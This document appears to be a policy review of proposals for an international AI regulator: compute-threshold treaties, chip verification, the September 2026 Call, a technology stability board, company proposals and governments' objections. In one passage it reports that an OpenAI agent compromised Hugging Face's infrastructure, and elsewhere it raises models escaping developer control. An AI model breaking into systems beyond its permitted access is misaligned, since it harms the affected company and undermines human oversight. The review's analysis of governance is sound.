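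A monopoly could end the race between companies and between countries because it would have no competitors. But the consortium's members would have to agree on who could use its models and for what, and a single theft of the weights could end the monopoly. Scholefield and colleagues decided against exempting an international laboratory from the rules in their treaty, so a laboratory like MAGIC would face the same rules as a company.

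The remaining institution that Ho and colleagues propose, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would acquire or develop AI for countries that companies serve badly. It could pay for models in neglected languages, for example, or negotiate lower prices. Governments could also reserve its technology for countries that accepted safety rules, which would give states without AI companies a reason to join. For many of the countries that want more computing power, supplying AI would probably be an international body's most attractive function. It would also be expensive, because a model is of little use without reliable electricity and people who know how to apply it. People might also be tempted to steal or misuse any system powerful enough to be worth sharing.

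### A treaty with a conditional pause

After reviewing other people's proposals, Scholefield and colleagues wrote their own, the conditional AI safety treaty. Developers would have to pause only if auditors found that a model posed an unacceptable risk. The treaty would work roughly as follows:

1. National AI safety institutes set a limit on the computing power used in training, above which the rules apply, and revise it as needed.
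2. Institutes or other public bodies test each model above the limit at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's information security and how it manages risk.
4. If the institutes are not convinced that the risk is acceptable, the member states make sure that development pauses.

Providers of computing power would also have to identify their customers and report how much each customer used. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and the United States and China would both need to join.

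This would be a large change for the institutes, most of which cannot now demand access to a model, let alone stop one. The science may not be ready either. The British institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work the review cites, gives one reason. A model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers them well may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

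Nuclear regulators have a firmer basis for such decisions. The American regulator has set a target of less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, so the institutes would have to rely on judgement, perhaps while their own governments pressed them to let national companies continue.

The treaty also leaves enforcement to each state. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion, but a government would still have to halt its own companies.

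### A ban above 10²⁴ operations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in 2025, is the strictest of the detailed plans. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about AI. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. They think nobody knows how to control such a system and that governments should stop companies from building one, possibly for decades.

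The agreement measures training in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council governing the agreement, and other powerful states could join.

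A rule of thumb is enough to estimate which models these thresholds would cover. The computation used to train a model is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of words in its training data).

| Model | Calculation | Operations | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹² | 6 × 10²¹ | Free |
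| Invented, 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 7.2 × 10²³ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Invented, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 15.6 trillion tokens | 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Banned |

Llama 3.1 405B, the model that the institutes' network tested in November 2024, took 38 times as much training as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They estimate that two open-weight models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the limit.

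The ban would also reach well beyond the largest companies. An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 560,000 chip-hours and cost $1.1 million at $2 an hour, which many start-ups could afford.

#### Why the draft also restricts research

The agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the speed given above, so a group with 16 unmonitored chips would pass the lower line of 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach the upper line of 10²⁴. The chip limit therefore protects well against a secret run above the upper line but poorly against one just above the lower line.

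Better algorithms would make even the upper limit less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, an ability that had taken 10²⁴ operations would take a ninth as many, and the same 16 chips could reach it in a little over five months. After several more years, ordinary computers might be enough.

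For this reason, the agreement would also prohibit some research into better AI. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

Critics can reasonably reply that a state which tracks its researchers and controls its computers has acquired dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues concede some of this but consider the alternative worse. They write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This answer will mostly persuade readers who already expect superintelligence soon, because anyone who thinks it is distant would be accepting surveillance now to prevent something that may not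 happen for decades.

They also argue against delaying a pause, because controlling everyone who can run a dangerous model once it exists is harder than preventing one large training run, and because the longer governments wait, the more chips there will be to find. They acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and propose starting with measures that build confidence.

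#### Where other proposals draw the line

Other authors have chosen very different limits. Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at a thousandth of the amount that Scher and colleagues would ban. Tolga Bilge has drafted a treaty that would set up its own joint laboratory, and the campaign group PauseAI has also published a plan. In the table, the limits from other proposals and from law come from Scholefield and colleagues' review.

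| Proposal or law | Operations in training | Above that number |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, treaty on a compute cap | 10²¹ | Regulation begins |
| Scher and colleagues, lower line | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Bilge, joint laboratory | 10²³ | Only the laboratory may develop models |
| Trager and colleagues, certification | 10²⁴ | Firms need a licence |
| Miotti and Wasil, MAGIC | 10²⁴ | Only the consortium may develop models |
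| Scher and colleagues, upper line | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Regulation begins |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law treats the model as a systemic risk |
| Bilge, upper line | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban, even for the joint laboratory |
| President Biden's order of 2023, since revoked | 10²⁶ | Developers report to the government |

The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest. This is partly because a government can require reports from a few companies without doing much harm if it sets the threshold badly, while people who want to prevent catastrophe would rather set it too low than too high. Many proposals would have officials revise the threshold regularly, one of them as often as every couple of months.

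There is also disagreement about what to count. A developer can improve a model after its main training or let it compute for longer before it answers, and a limit on operations in the main training would cover neither. A high number of operations is a useful warning that a model may be dangerous, but it does not measure how dangerous the model is.

### How inspectors would count chips

The attraction of computing power is that inspectors can find it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, which come from only a few suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues rank the ways of checking them from most to least feasible:

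- Customs and financial records can show who bought chips and where they went.
- Satellites, infrared cameras and electricity records can reveal a large data centre.
- Inspectors can visit a site, either routinely or after another state has raised a suspicion.
- Devices inside the chips could report their location or detect forbidden uses, but this needs more research, and owners might have to modify or replace older chips.

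Scher and colleagues would combine most of these methods. Their inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, partly to tell whether an owner was training a new model or running an existing one. The researchers also insist on tracing the chips already in use, because each power would otherwise assume the other was hiding some.

A government that is complying with the rules might still refuse inspections because they could expose its secrets. Ho and colleagues hope that automated monitoring could check a training run without revealing the details. But they also recall that negotiators struggled to agree on verification for chemical weapons and failed to agree on it for biological ones. States have been cautious even where they did agree. In the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty, no member used its right to request a short-notice challenge inspection.

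### The clause in the September Call

Norway and Finland's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, issued in September 2026, has only one clause on a new body. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

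The wording is cautious. Governments would only "explore" creating the institution, and would "build on existing international mechanisms", so a reluctant state could propose expanding one of those instead. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or publishing a method for others to use. Under "convene", the institution could call a meeting but would have no power over what happens there.

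The clause also does not specify who would set a threshold. Getting all UN members to agree on each one could take years. A panel of experts would be faster, but a government might reject a number it had not approved. A workable compromise would be for governments to agree on the kinds of danger and for experts to set the test and the pass mark, with a date for revising both.

Setting the pass mark is difficult. Righetti suggests a controlled trial of whether a model could help people without expert knowledge to create a biological weapon. Suppose that 20 out of 100 volunteers completed a harmless version of the task using the internet, and 35 out of another 100 completed it with the model's help. Some governments would see a serious danger in that difference and others would not. They need to decide before the trial how large a difference would count as a serious danger, because afterwards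 everyone will know whose model is at stake.

The developer will usually be the first to know that a model is dangerous. A national institute can test the model only if it has access, which Britain's institute briefly lost in September 2026. An international institution without its own right of access would depend on the developer and national institutes, and might learn about a dangerous model from the press. A duty to report would help, but companies might then avoid running the test that would trigger it, so they must also have a duty to test.

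At the meeting, ministers could share information, recommend that the developer delay its release, or agree that each government would act under its own laws. They could not order a company to stop unless a treaty or national law let them. Similarly, the WHO's members can ignore its emergency recommendations.

Timing is also a problem, because developers measure a capability after training the model, and the ministers would be meeting about a capability that already existed. A threshold on computing power applies before training starts, but it might trigger many meetings about harmless models. One solution is to set an early warning at a lower level of capability, so that governments meet before the danger is severe.

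To make the clause work, a drafter could add two sentences: "A developer or institute that finds a model has crossed a threshold will notify the institution within three days. Members will meet within ten days and may recommend, by a two-thirds vote, that the developer delay release." The clause would still contain no binding order, but it would specify who has to act and when.

### Carney's technology stability board

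In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a global body for "technology stability" based on the Financial Stability Board, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney chaired the board from 2011 to 2018.

G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 financial crisis. The board brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and groups of regulators, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). It also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups. Its members, which include the United States and China, discuss dangers to the financial system and recommend common rules. The board cannot force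 a country to adopt these rules and does not examine individual banks.

Under this model, governments could start with a small group and a small secretariat, probably without a treaty, and could keep their legal powers. It may be the most acceptable kind of international body for countries that dislike the idea of a world regulator.

The financial board can leave enforcement to its members because they have central banks and regulators that can order a bank to change its behaviour. Most countries have no authority with similar power over AI developers, so a technology board could recommend a good test that few of its members had the legal right to carry out.

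Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has described a more ambitious board. After talking to his G7 counterparts on 22 September, he said it would evaluate AI models before companies released them. If its own staff did this, the board would need testers, computing power, and access to secret models. The financial board has no equivalent of these. The AI board would be much closer to the financial board if national institutes did the testing and it compared their results. Canada should decide who would do the testing before it circulates a draft, because a government might accept one version and refuse the other.

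Canada has continued to press for an international body. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026) reports that in November Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" and mentioned dangers to the economy, democracy and human dignity, as well as biological ones. In *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, Karadeglija (2026) reports that on 3 December Solomon wanted something set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent. This is a broad list of dangers for a new board, and the financial board it is modelled on covers only finance.

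### What the companies want

Some of the strongest calls for an international body have come from the companies it would oversee. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. It had found signs that AI models were starting to help build their successors, which could speed up progress and make people more likely to lose control of AI.

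A week later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They expected AI systems to be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* presents both companies' statements as calls for an organisation, though it quotes Anthropic only on slowing down.

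Later that month, company leaders took a narrower version to the G7 summit in Evian, France. According to the Canadian news site The Logic, Altman proposed a forum for countries to agree on standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly wanted the United States to lead any such effort. OpenAI's Chris Lehane described the proposed forum to reporters as one for democratic countries, according to Semafor. Carney compared this forum, too, with the Financial Stability Board.

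Hassabis based his proposal on a different financial body, FINRA. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that he wanted an American-led body to vet frontier models before release and to slow the industry if needed. FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms, which pay for it and have to follow its rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, oversees FINRA and can overrule it. An international version would have no such overseer unless governments created one.

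The companies may well gain. Large developers can afford tests and lawyers more easily than small ones, so strict standards could keep out new competitors. Lehane hoped the standards would help secure continued access to frontier models, which for OpenAI also means continued access to foreign customers. A plan limited to democracies would leave out Chinese rivals, and the trade publication PYMNTS compares it to "a kind of NATO for AI". A company can also use the prospect of an international body to argue against a national law.

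OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when they made their statements. Gizmodo mentions the concern that duties to shareholders could outweigh safety, but it interprets the statements more as a warning that the companies may soon be unable to restrain themselves. On that interpretation, the share sales make outside control more necessary.

Defenders can also point out that OpenAI's founders asked for an international agency in 2023, three years before these sales, and that an agency with real power to slow development would hurt the leading companies most. A proposal can also be sound even if its proponents would profit from it. For example, rules that prevent financial panics benefit both banks and their customers.

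This defence depends on the body having that power. A forum that only agreed on standards could give the companies most of the advantages and few of the burdens. Brookings recommends that the G7 accept the companies' offer, but that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the results be enforceable. Governments could also require that no developer vote on a threshold its own model might cross, and that small developers pay less for tests. The companies' response to such conditions would be better evidence of their motives than their statements in June.

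## Why some governments oppose an international regulator

US officials rejected global governance of AI in June 2026, the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI raised the idea of slowing AI development worldwide. American opposition matters most because most of the companies that an international regulator would oversee are American. Other governments share some of the objections, but several object only to a particular forum and might accept a regulator with the same powers in a different one.

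### American statements since 2025

American officials have hardened their language since early 2025. In Paris that February, Vice President J.D. Vance warned against "excessive regulation" (The Hill, *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*), but he still wanted international regimes that would help the technology grow. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" (Axios, 2025). A month later, American diplomats told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI "through the UN or other global bodies" were counterproductive (United States, *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, 2025).

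In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) completely rejected global governance of AI. He described joining international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and complained that the UN's Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, was slightly more open to international coordination on 1 June 2026. He said the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of ...", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But officials were still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes.

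On 25 June, Helberg presented a declaration on AI opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau spoke more bluntly at the same event, saying he wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing at the UN and in the new organisation that China has promoted.

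The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that thirty-five countries signed the declaration and names Finland and Norway among Pax Silica's members. Three months later, the two countries' leaders launched the September Call, which asked UN members to explore an international institution for AI. Joining the American group evidently did not commit Finland and Norway to the American view of such institutions.

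### What the G20 ministers accepted

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and hosted ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1–2 September. Before the meeting, a White House official said the US would press members not to set up new regulatory organisations to oversee AI development, according to *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) describes the request more broadly, as covering any new institution for governing AI. The narrower request would still allow governments to set up a body that only compared national test results.

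The ministers adopted neither version. Their *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (G20, 2026), published on 2 September, contains no clause against new AI bodies. In the closest passage, the ministers ask each member to make its own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies, but they leave room for "engagement in international discussions". A government that wants an international regulator can treat negotiations over one as such engagement.

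The ministers also supported a longer set of principles, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these, governments aim to apply existing sector rules where appropriate and to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". They also aim to weigh the downsides of adopting a technology late and to promote voluntary international cooperation. Neither text mentions frontier models or loss of control. Supporters of new rules could argue that loss of control is a novel problem that existing law does not cover.

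Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries agree", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The count is loose, because the G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and the ministers issued the innovation statement only in the name of those "who assembled in Chapel Hill". MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China agreed only in part to a separate statement by finance ministers, objecting to passages on trade imbalances and debt. Because China was willing to object to parts of an American text that week, its acceptance of the innovation statement was probably deliberate.

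China gave up little by accepting the text. It has long defended national sovereignty, and voluntary cooperation does not conflict with its support for the UN. The most surprising passage for China to accept is the one where ministers affirm that consumers will choose the best AI models "through free market competition". But ministers also recognise a role for standards in the same paragraph, and China's open-weight models compete well on price.

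Other governments could accept the text for similar reasons. The words "where appropriate" let the EU keep its AI law. Canada had planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety", and its prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed his technology stability board the same month. The statement shows that G20 governments can agree on a preference for existing rules, but it is poor evidence that they oppose an international body.

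### Whether national institutes are enough

A national institute can test models, keep secrets and advise a government that has the power to pass laws. Opponents argue that if every government with a serious AI industry has such an institute, an international regulator would add cost and delay but little safety. Britain used a version of this argument in 2023, when its summit representative, Matt Clifford, played down the idea of a single new institution.

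The American objection is more about accountability. Kratsios said in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local", because it has to serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people". Unlike officials in Washington, who answer to American voters, the staff of an international regulator would not answer to any particular public.

The main difficulty is that AI models cross borders more easily than institutes' powers do. A country that imports a model has to rely on tests done in the country that built it, or test the model after release. Many countries could do neither well. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said in the Security Council debate that only ten of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules on information technology.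 Even Britain, which has one of the strongest institutes, lost access to new models for 17 days in 2026 because the American government asked companies not to share them.

Britain does not now treat its own institute as sufficient. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Security Council that the institute had "more dedicated researchers than anywhere else in the world", but he presented it alongside the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. The existence of national institutes is a persuasive argument against an international body that would repeat their tests, but a much weaker one against a body that would secure access for them or help them compare results.

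### Whether regulation costs more than it prevents

The economic objection is that rules delay the benefits of AI, such as new medicines and higher productivity. International rules are especially slow to correct because many governments have to agree on each change. Opponents conclude that a regulator would probably do more harm than good. Kratsios compared AI with nuclear power, which he described as a foundation for abundance that the world had "abandoned and left unrealized".

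Delaying a useful model causes harm that supporters of regulation sometimes overlook. Suppose that a new medical model would save 1,000 lives a month, and that an international test would delay it by three months. The delay would lead to 3,000 deaths. If the test also reduced the probability of an accident that would kill a million people, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, if the reduction were more than 0.3 percentage points, because 0.003 × 1,000,000 is 3,000.

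These numbers are invented, but they show that the two sides disagree about how likely such an accident is. Kratsios referred to "so-called existential risk" at the UN and "speculative risks" in New Delhi. If such an accident is almost impossible, the test wastes lives. But if its probability is a few per cent and testing could remove much of that risk, the test loses few lives compared with the number it can be expected to save.

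A regulator could also limit how much it slows adoption by examining only the few most capable models and leaving ordinary uses to national law. Some regulation may speed adoption up. Kratsios himself named lack of trust as one of the main obstacles to AI use in America, and said that policies to protect the public were necessary to earn that trust, though he meant national policies. His nuclear example also partly supports the other side, since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against nuclear power.

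The American position suits American companies, as Geo News points out, because safety requirements could slow their releases and cut their profits, though that does not make the position wrong. Not every company leader at Chapel Hill agreed with it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged G20 governments to set up safety testing, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*.

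### Sovereignty and the fear of capture

American officials argue that a people should decide through its own government how to use AI, so an outside body should not be able to overrule that decision. They also argue that rival states would get votes and staff positions in the body and use them to write rules in their own favour. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Nextgov, says Chinese companies have influenced international efforts while "attempting to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance".

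Russia fears that Western states would control an international regulator. Its representative told the Security Council that Western states were overrepresented there and might impose "a narrow self-serving approach" to preserve their technological lead. Requiring both sides to agree to every decision could reassure them, but the regulator would then be unable to act against either side without its consent, and the main reason for having a regulator is to be able to do so. A panel of technical experts with fixed terms might be harder for either side to control, though governments would still fight over the appointments.

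The best reply to the sovereignty objection is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. Each government can decide whether limits on other states are worth the freedom it gives up. It could also keep enforcement domestic, as in the proposals for certifying national regulators. Attaf even used sovereignty to argue for international law, suggesting that the UN convention against cybercrime could help states protect their control over their own data.

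Staying out may also make capture more likely. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the Action Plan aims to counter Chinese influence in governance bodies, but that Kratsios's speech pointed towards shrinking the bodies' role instead of leading them. If the United States stays out, China will have more say in whatever other countries build. American officials could answer that a body without the United States would have little power over frontier AI, whoever led it. They may be right as long as American companies remain ahead.

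Countries that buy American AI face a different threat to their sovereignty. Kratsios told them that American companies could build infrastructure for them: "They build it; it's yours." But later in 2026 the administration refused to make the most advanced models available to foreign nationals. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that this will make American AI harder to export. A decision in Washington can cut off a country that depends on those models. An international agreement on access might make such a country more independent.

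### Frontier models as national security secrets

The security objection has three premises:

1. The most capable models give a state an advantage in cyber operations, intelligence and war.
2. An inspector who examines a model closely will learn what it can do, and perhaps how to copy it or attack it.
3. Some of an international regulator's inspectors would come from rival states or be vulnerable to their spies.

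It follows that a government should not open its best models to such inspectors. American officials do not seem to have made the whole argument in one official text, but their statements and actions support it. Kratsios told the Security Council that AI would have "revolutionary applications for war and for peace". The White House also asked companies to withhold new models from British testers, which fits the same reasoning.

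The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by an American supplier, so the US government is unlikely to accept them from a foreign inspector. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused a contract allowing "any lawful use" of its models. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later blocked the designation.

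The risk of exposing secrets is probably the strongest objection to unrestricted inspection, especially of a model's weights, which a thief could copy in full. But inspectors do not always need the weights. They could, for instance, watch the developer's staff run an agreed test and take away only the result. The United States already admits international inspectors to chemical plants, where companies also have secrets to protect.

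A treaty could exempt military models, much as nuclear inspectors leave the weapons of the recognised nuclear powers alone. The exemption would make the treaty easier to accept, but a government could evade it by labelling any model it wanted to hide as military. Dual use is a harder problem, because the same frontier model may serve both hospitals and armed forces. Negotiators would have to decide whether to exempt the model itself or only particular versions and uses.

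### Whether existing organisations can do the work

Governments already have bodies for finance, telecommunications, weapons and technical standards. These bodies have expertise and members, so using them would be faster than creating a new one. Russia made this argument about military and security questions. Its representative said that AI-assisted cyberattacks belonged in the UN's mechanism on the security of information technology, and autonomous weapons in an existing group of government experts.

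India takes a similar view of arms control. *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'* (George, 2025) gives India's position that states should settle such issues "in an inclusive and transparent manner within the appropriate forums", and points to the UN's Disarmament Commission. Neither country was discussing tests of civilian frontier models, so neither statement rules out a body for that purpose.

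Existing organisations can notice dangers in their own fields. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, Stan reports, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. But the board can't examine the model that causes the threat. A financial regulator can tell a bank how to use AI, and a medical regulator can tell a hospital, but neither is responsible for a model that helps somebody make a weapon or escapes its developer's control.

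Russia's representative also weakened its case by conceding that the military forums had not yet agreed on basic questions, including terminology. Governments could avoid creating another institution by giving an existing organisation new staff and a right of access to models. But they would still need to agree on the new powers, which the United States opposes.

### Whether it is too early

One argument against an international regulator is that governments may not yet understand AI well enough to write good rules. Experts disagree about the risks, models change within months, and treaties are hard to amend, so a regulator set up now might enforce the wrong rules for decades. The Russian representative said that "no one in the world fully understands all the risks", though he was arguing that the risks were serious. He did call it "at the very least premature" to move sensitive military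 questions from specialised forums to the Security Council.

In September 2024, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, discussed an international AI agency in its final report but did not recommend creating one at that stage. It instead proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and an office in the UN secretariat. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* describes the intended result as a "distributed architecture", in which several institutions share the work.

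The advisory body preferred light arrangements because large international institutions are hard to build. But it thought governments might need a stronger institution, able to monitor and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

That condition is much closer to being met than it was in 2024. In 2026 an OpenAI agent compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, and a UN panel warned that AI was developing faster than scientific understanding and government policy, according to Geo News. The leaders behind the September Call cited similar incidents. A few companies, mostly in two countries, build the most capable models, so the risk is fairly concentrated too. These incidents were not catastrophes, so someone who sets the bar at catastrophe can still say it is too early.

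The practical reason has become stronger. Governments have created the scientific panel and the dialogue, but the United States now openly rejects anything more. The advisory body's reasons now support different conclusions, because an agency is needed more than in 2024 but governments are less likely to agree on one.

Governments can prepare despite uncertainty. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024, drawing on experience with climate change, that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards acting together. A first agreement could create a scientific assessment and a reporting duty, and set a date for deciding on further powers. If governments wait, companies and armed forces will come to depend on systems that governments might later want to restrict.

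### Whether anyone could verify compliance

Software is easy to copy and hide, so opponents argue that a state would be foolish to limit its own AI in return for a promise it cannot check. If some states cheat undetected, an agreement will restrain only those that comply. Liz Truss made a similar complaint about China before the Bletchley summit.

The American government has not quite made this argument about AI in its official statements, but it has the underlying worry. In its October 2025 statement to the disarmament committee, it condemned "persistent non-compliance by certain states" with arms control agreements, but also predicted that AI would "increase confidence" in them. If AI can help inspectors check weapons, it can presumably also help them search records of chip sales or electricity use.

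Bengio told the Security Council that countries might not trust one another, so agreements would need new methods of verification in both software and hardware. The United Arab Emirates, which is close to Washington, has already suggested a platform that would let Pax Silica members verify the location, control and authorised use of advanced American chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The platform would be used to enforce American trade rules, but an international regulator would need much the same information.

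Imperfect inspections can also deter cheating. If inspectors had an independent 50% chance each year of finding a secret data centre, it would have a one-in-eight chance of staying hidden for three years (0.5³ = 0.125). Many governments would not accept those odds for a project costing billions. The objection is harder to answer for smaller projects, particularly as better algorithms reduce the number of chips they need.

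### Whether a regulator would protect the leaders

Strict standards favour those who can already meet them. If a regulator also restricts chips, models or large training runs, countries that start late may never catch up. Kratsios warned in New Delhi that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries" from the AI economy. India has a related concern. George said governments should avoid the "stigmatisation of technologies" and that access for development "must not be restricted".

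Other developing countries worry about the leaders in AI too, but for many of them this is a reason to want more international governance. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council that a global framework would be necessary because a few countries and companies held "such immense power over the rest of the world". Panama's minister said, "What we urgently need is an international regulatory framework", and wanted independent audits of AI systems. Attaf, who called for equal access, pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of the world's capacity to store and process data.

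They reason that the leaders in AI will keep their advantage anyway if nobody regulates them. A regulator could reduce that advantage if poorer countries had a real vote, paid less for tests and received some access to AI in return for following the rules. Pakistan's defence minister asked for roughly this, insisting that developing countries should have "the capacity, access, and voice to shape AI governance".

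A limit on training is harder to make fair. It would bind the leading companies first, but they would keep their existing models, while newcomers could not build equally capable ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had this problem for more than 50 years. Negotiators could reduce the unfairness by requiring the leading companies to share the benefits of their models, though poorer countries have good reason to doubt such promises.

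The American alternative also gives the leaders in AI some protection. In an essay published two days before the Pax Silica summit, Helberg argued that countries should not spend heavily rebuilding technology that already exists elsewhere. Each should instead contribute something new to a group of trusted partners, according to Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies*. This may be good economic advice for a small country, but it also suits the country whose models the others would buy. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that critics say the group is centred on the United States and question its exclusion of Canada and Mexico, though he still considers it promising.

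### Opposing a body or opposing a forum

A drafter needs to know whether a government objects to the powers in a proposal or only to the institution that would hold them. The table draws mainly on governments' own statements.

| Government | What it opposes | What it accepts or wants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Global governance of AI in any forum | Voluntary cooperation, and perhaps coordination on specific harms |
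| China | Technology barriers and exclusive groups | A central role for the UN, and a new cooperation organisation |
| Russia | Work on AI in the Security Council, and summits with limited membership | UN coordination in which every state can take part |
| India | Restrictions on access for development | Governance and standards that address risks and spread benefits |
| Britain | In 2023, a single new institution | National testing, shared science and, since November 2026, independent checks under a G20 agreement |
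| Pakistan | Technological monopoly | Governance based on the UN's legitimacy |
| Panama and Sierra Leone | Leaving AI to a few countries and companies | An international framework |

Only the United States opposes global governance as such. Russia's objection is mostly about membership. Its representative said the documents from Bletchley, Seoul and Paris could not serve as a foundation for future work, because most developing countries had no part in them. He treated all three summits as meetings on military AI, although the Bletchley and Paris declarations do not cover it.

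China supports the UN and may favour an international AI body, but it may still resist an international regulator. Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that AI must remain under human control, but he did not offer to open Chinese models to inspectors. He wanted norms and standards "based on broad consensus", which would let a large country block any rule it disliked.

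India and Britain are easier to persuade if the regulator is designed to meet their concerns. India would need a firm guarantee of access to technology, preferably in the same clause as any restriction. Britain has moved from playing down the idea of a new institution to asking for outside checks on developers, so it may accept new powers if national institutes carry out most of the work.

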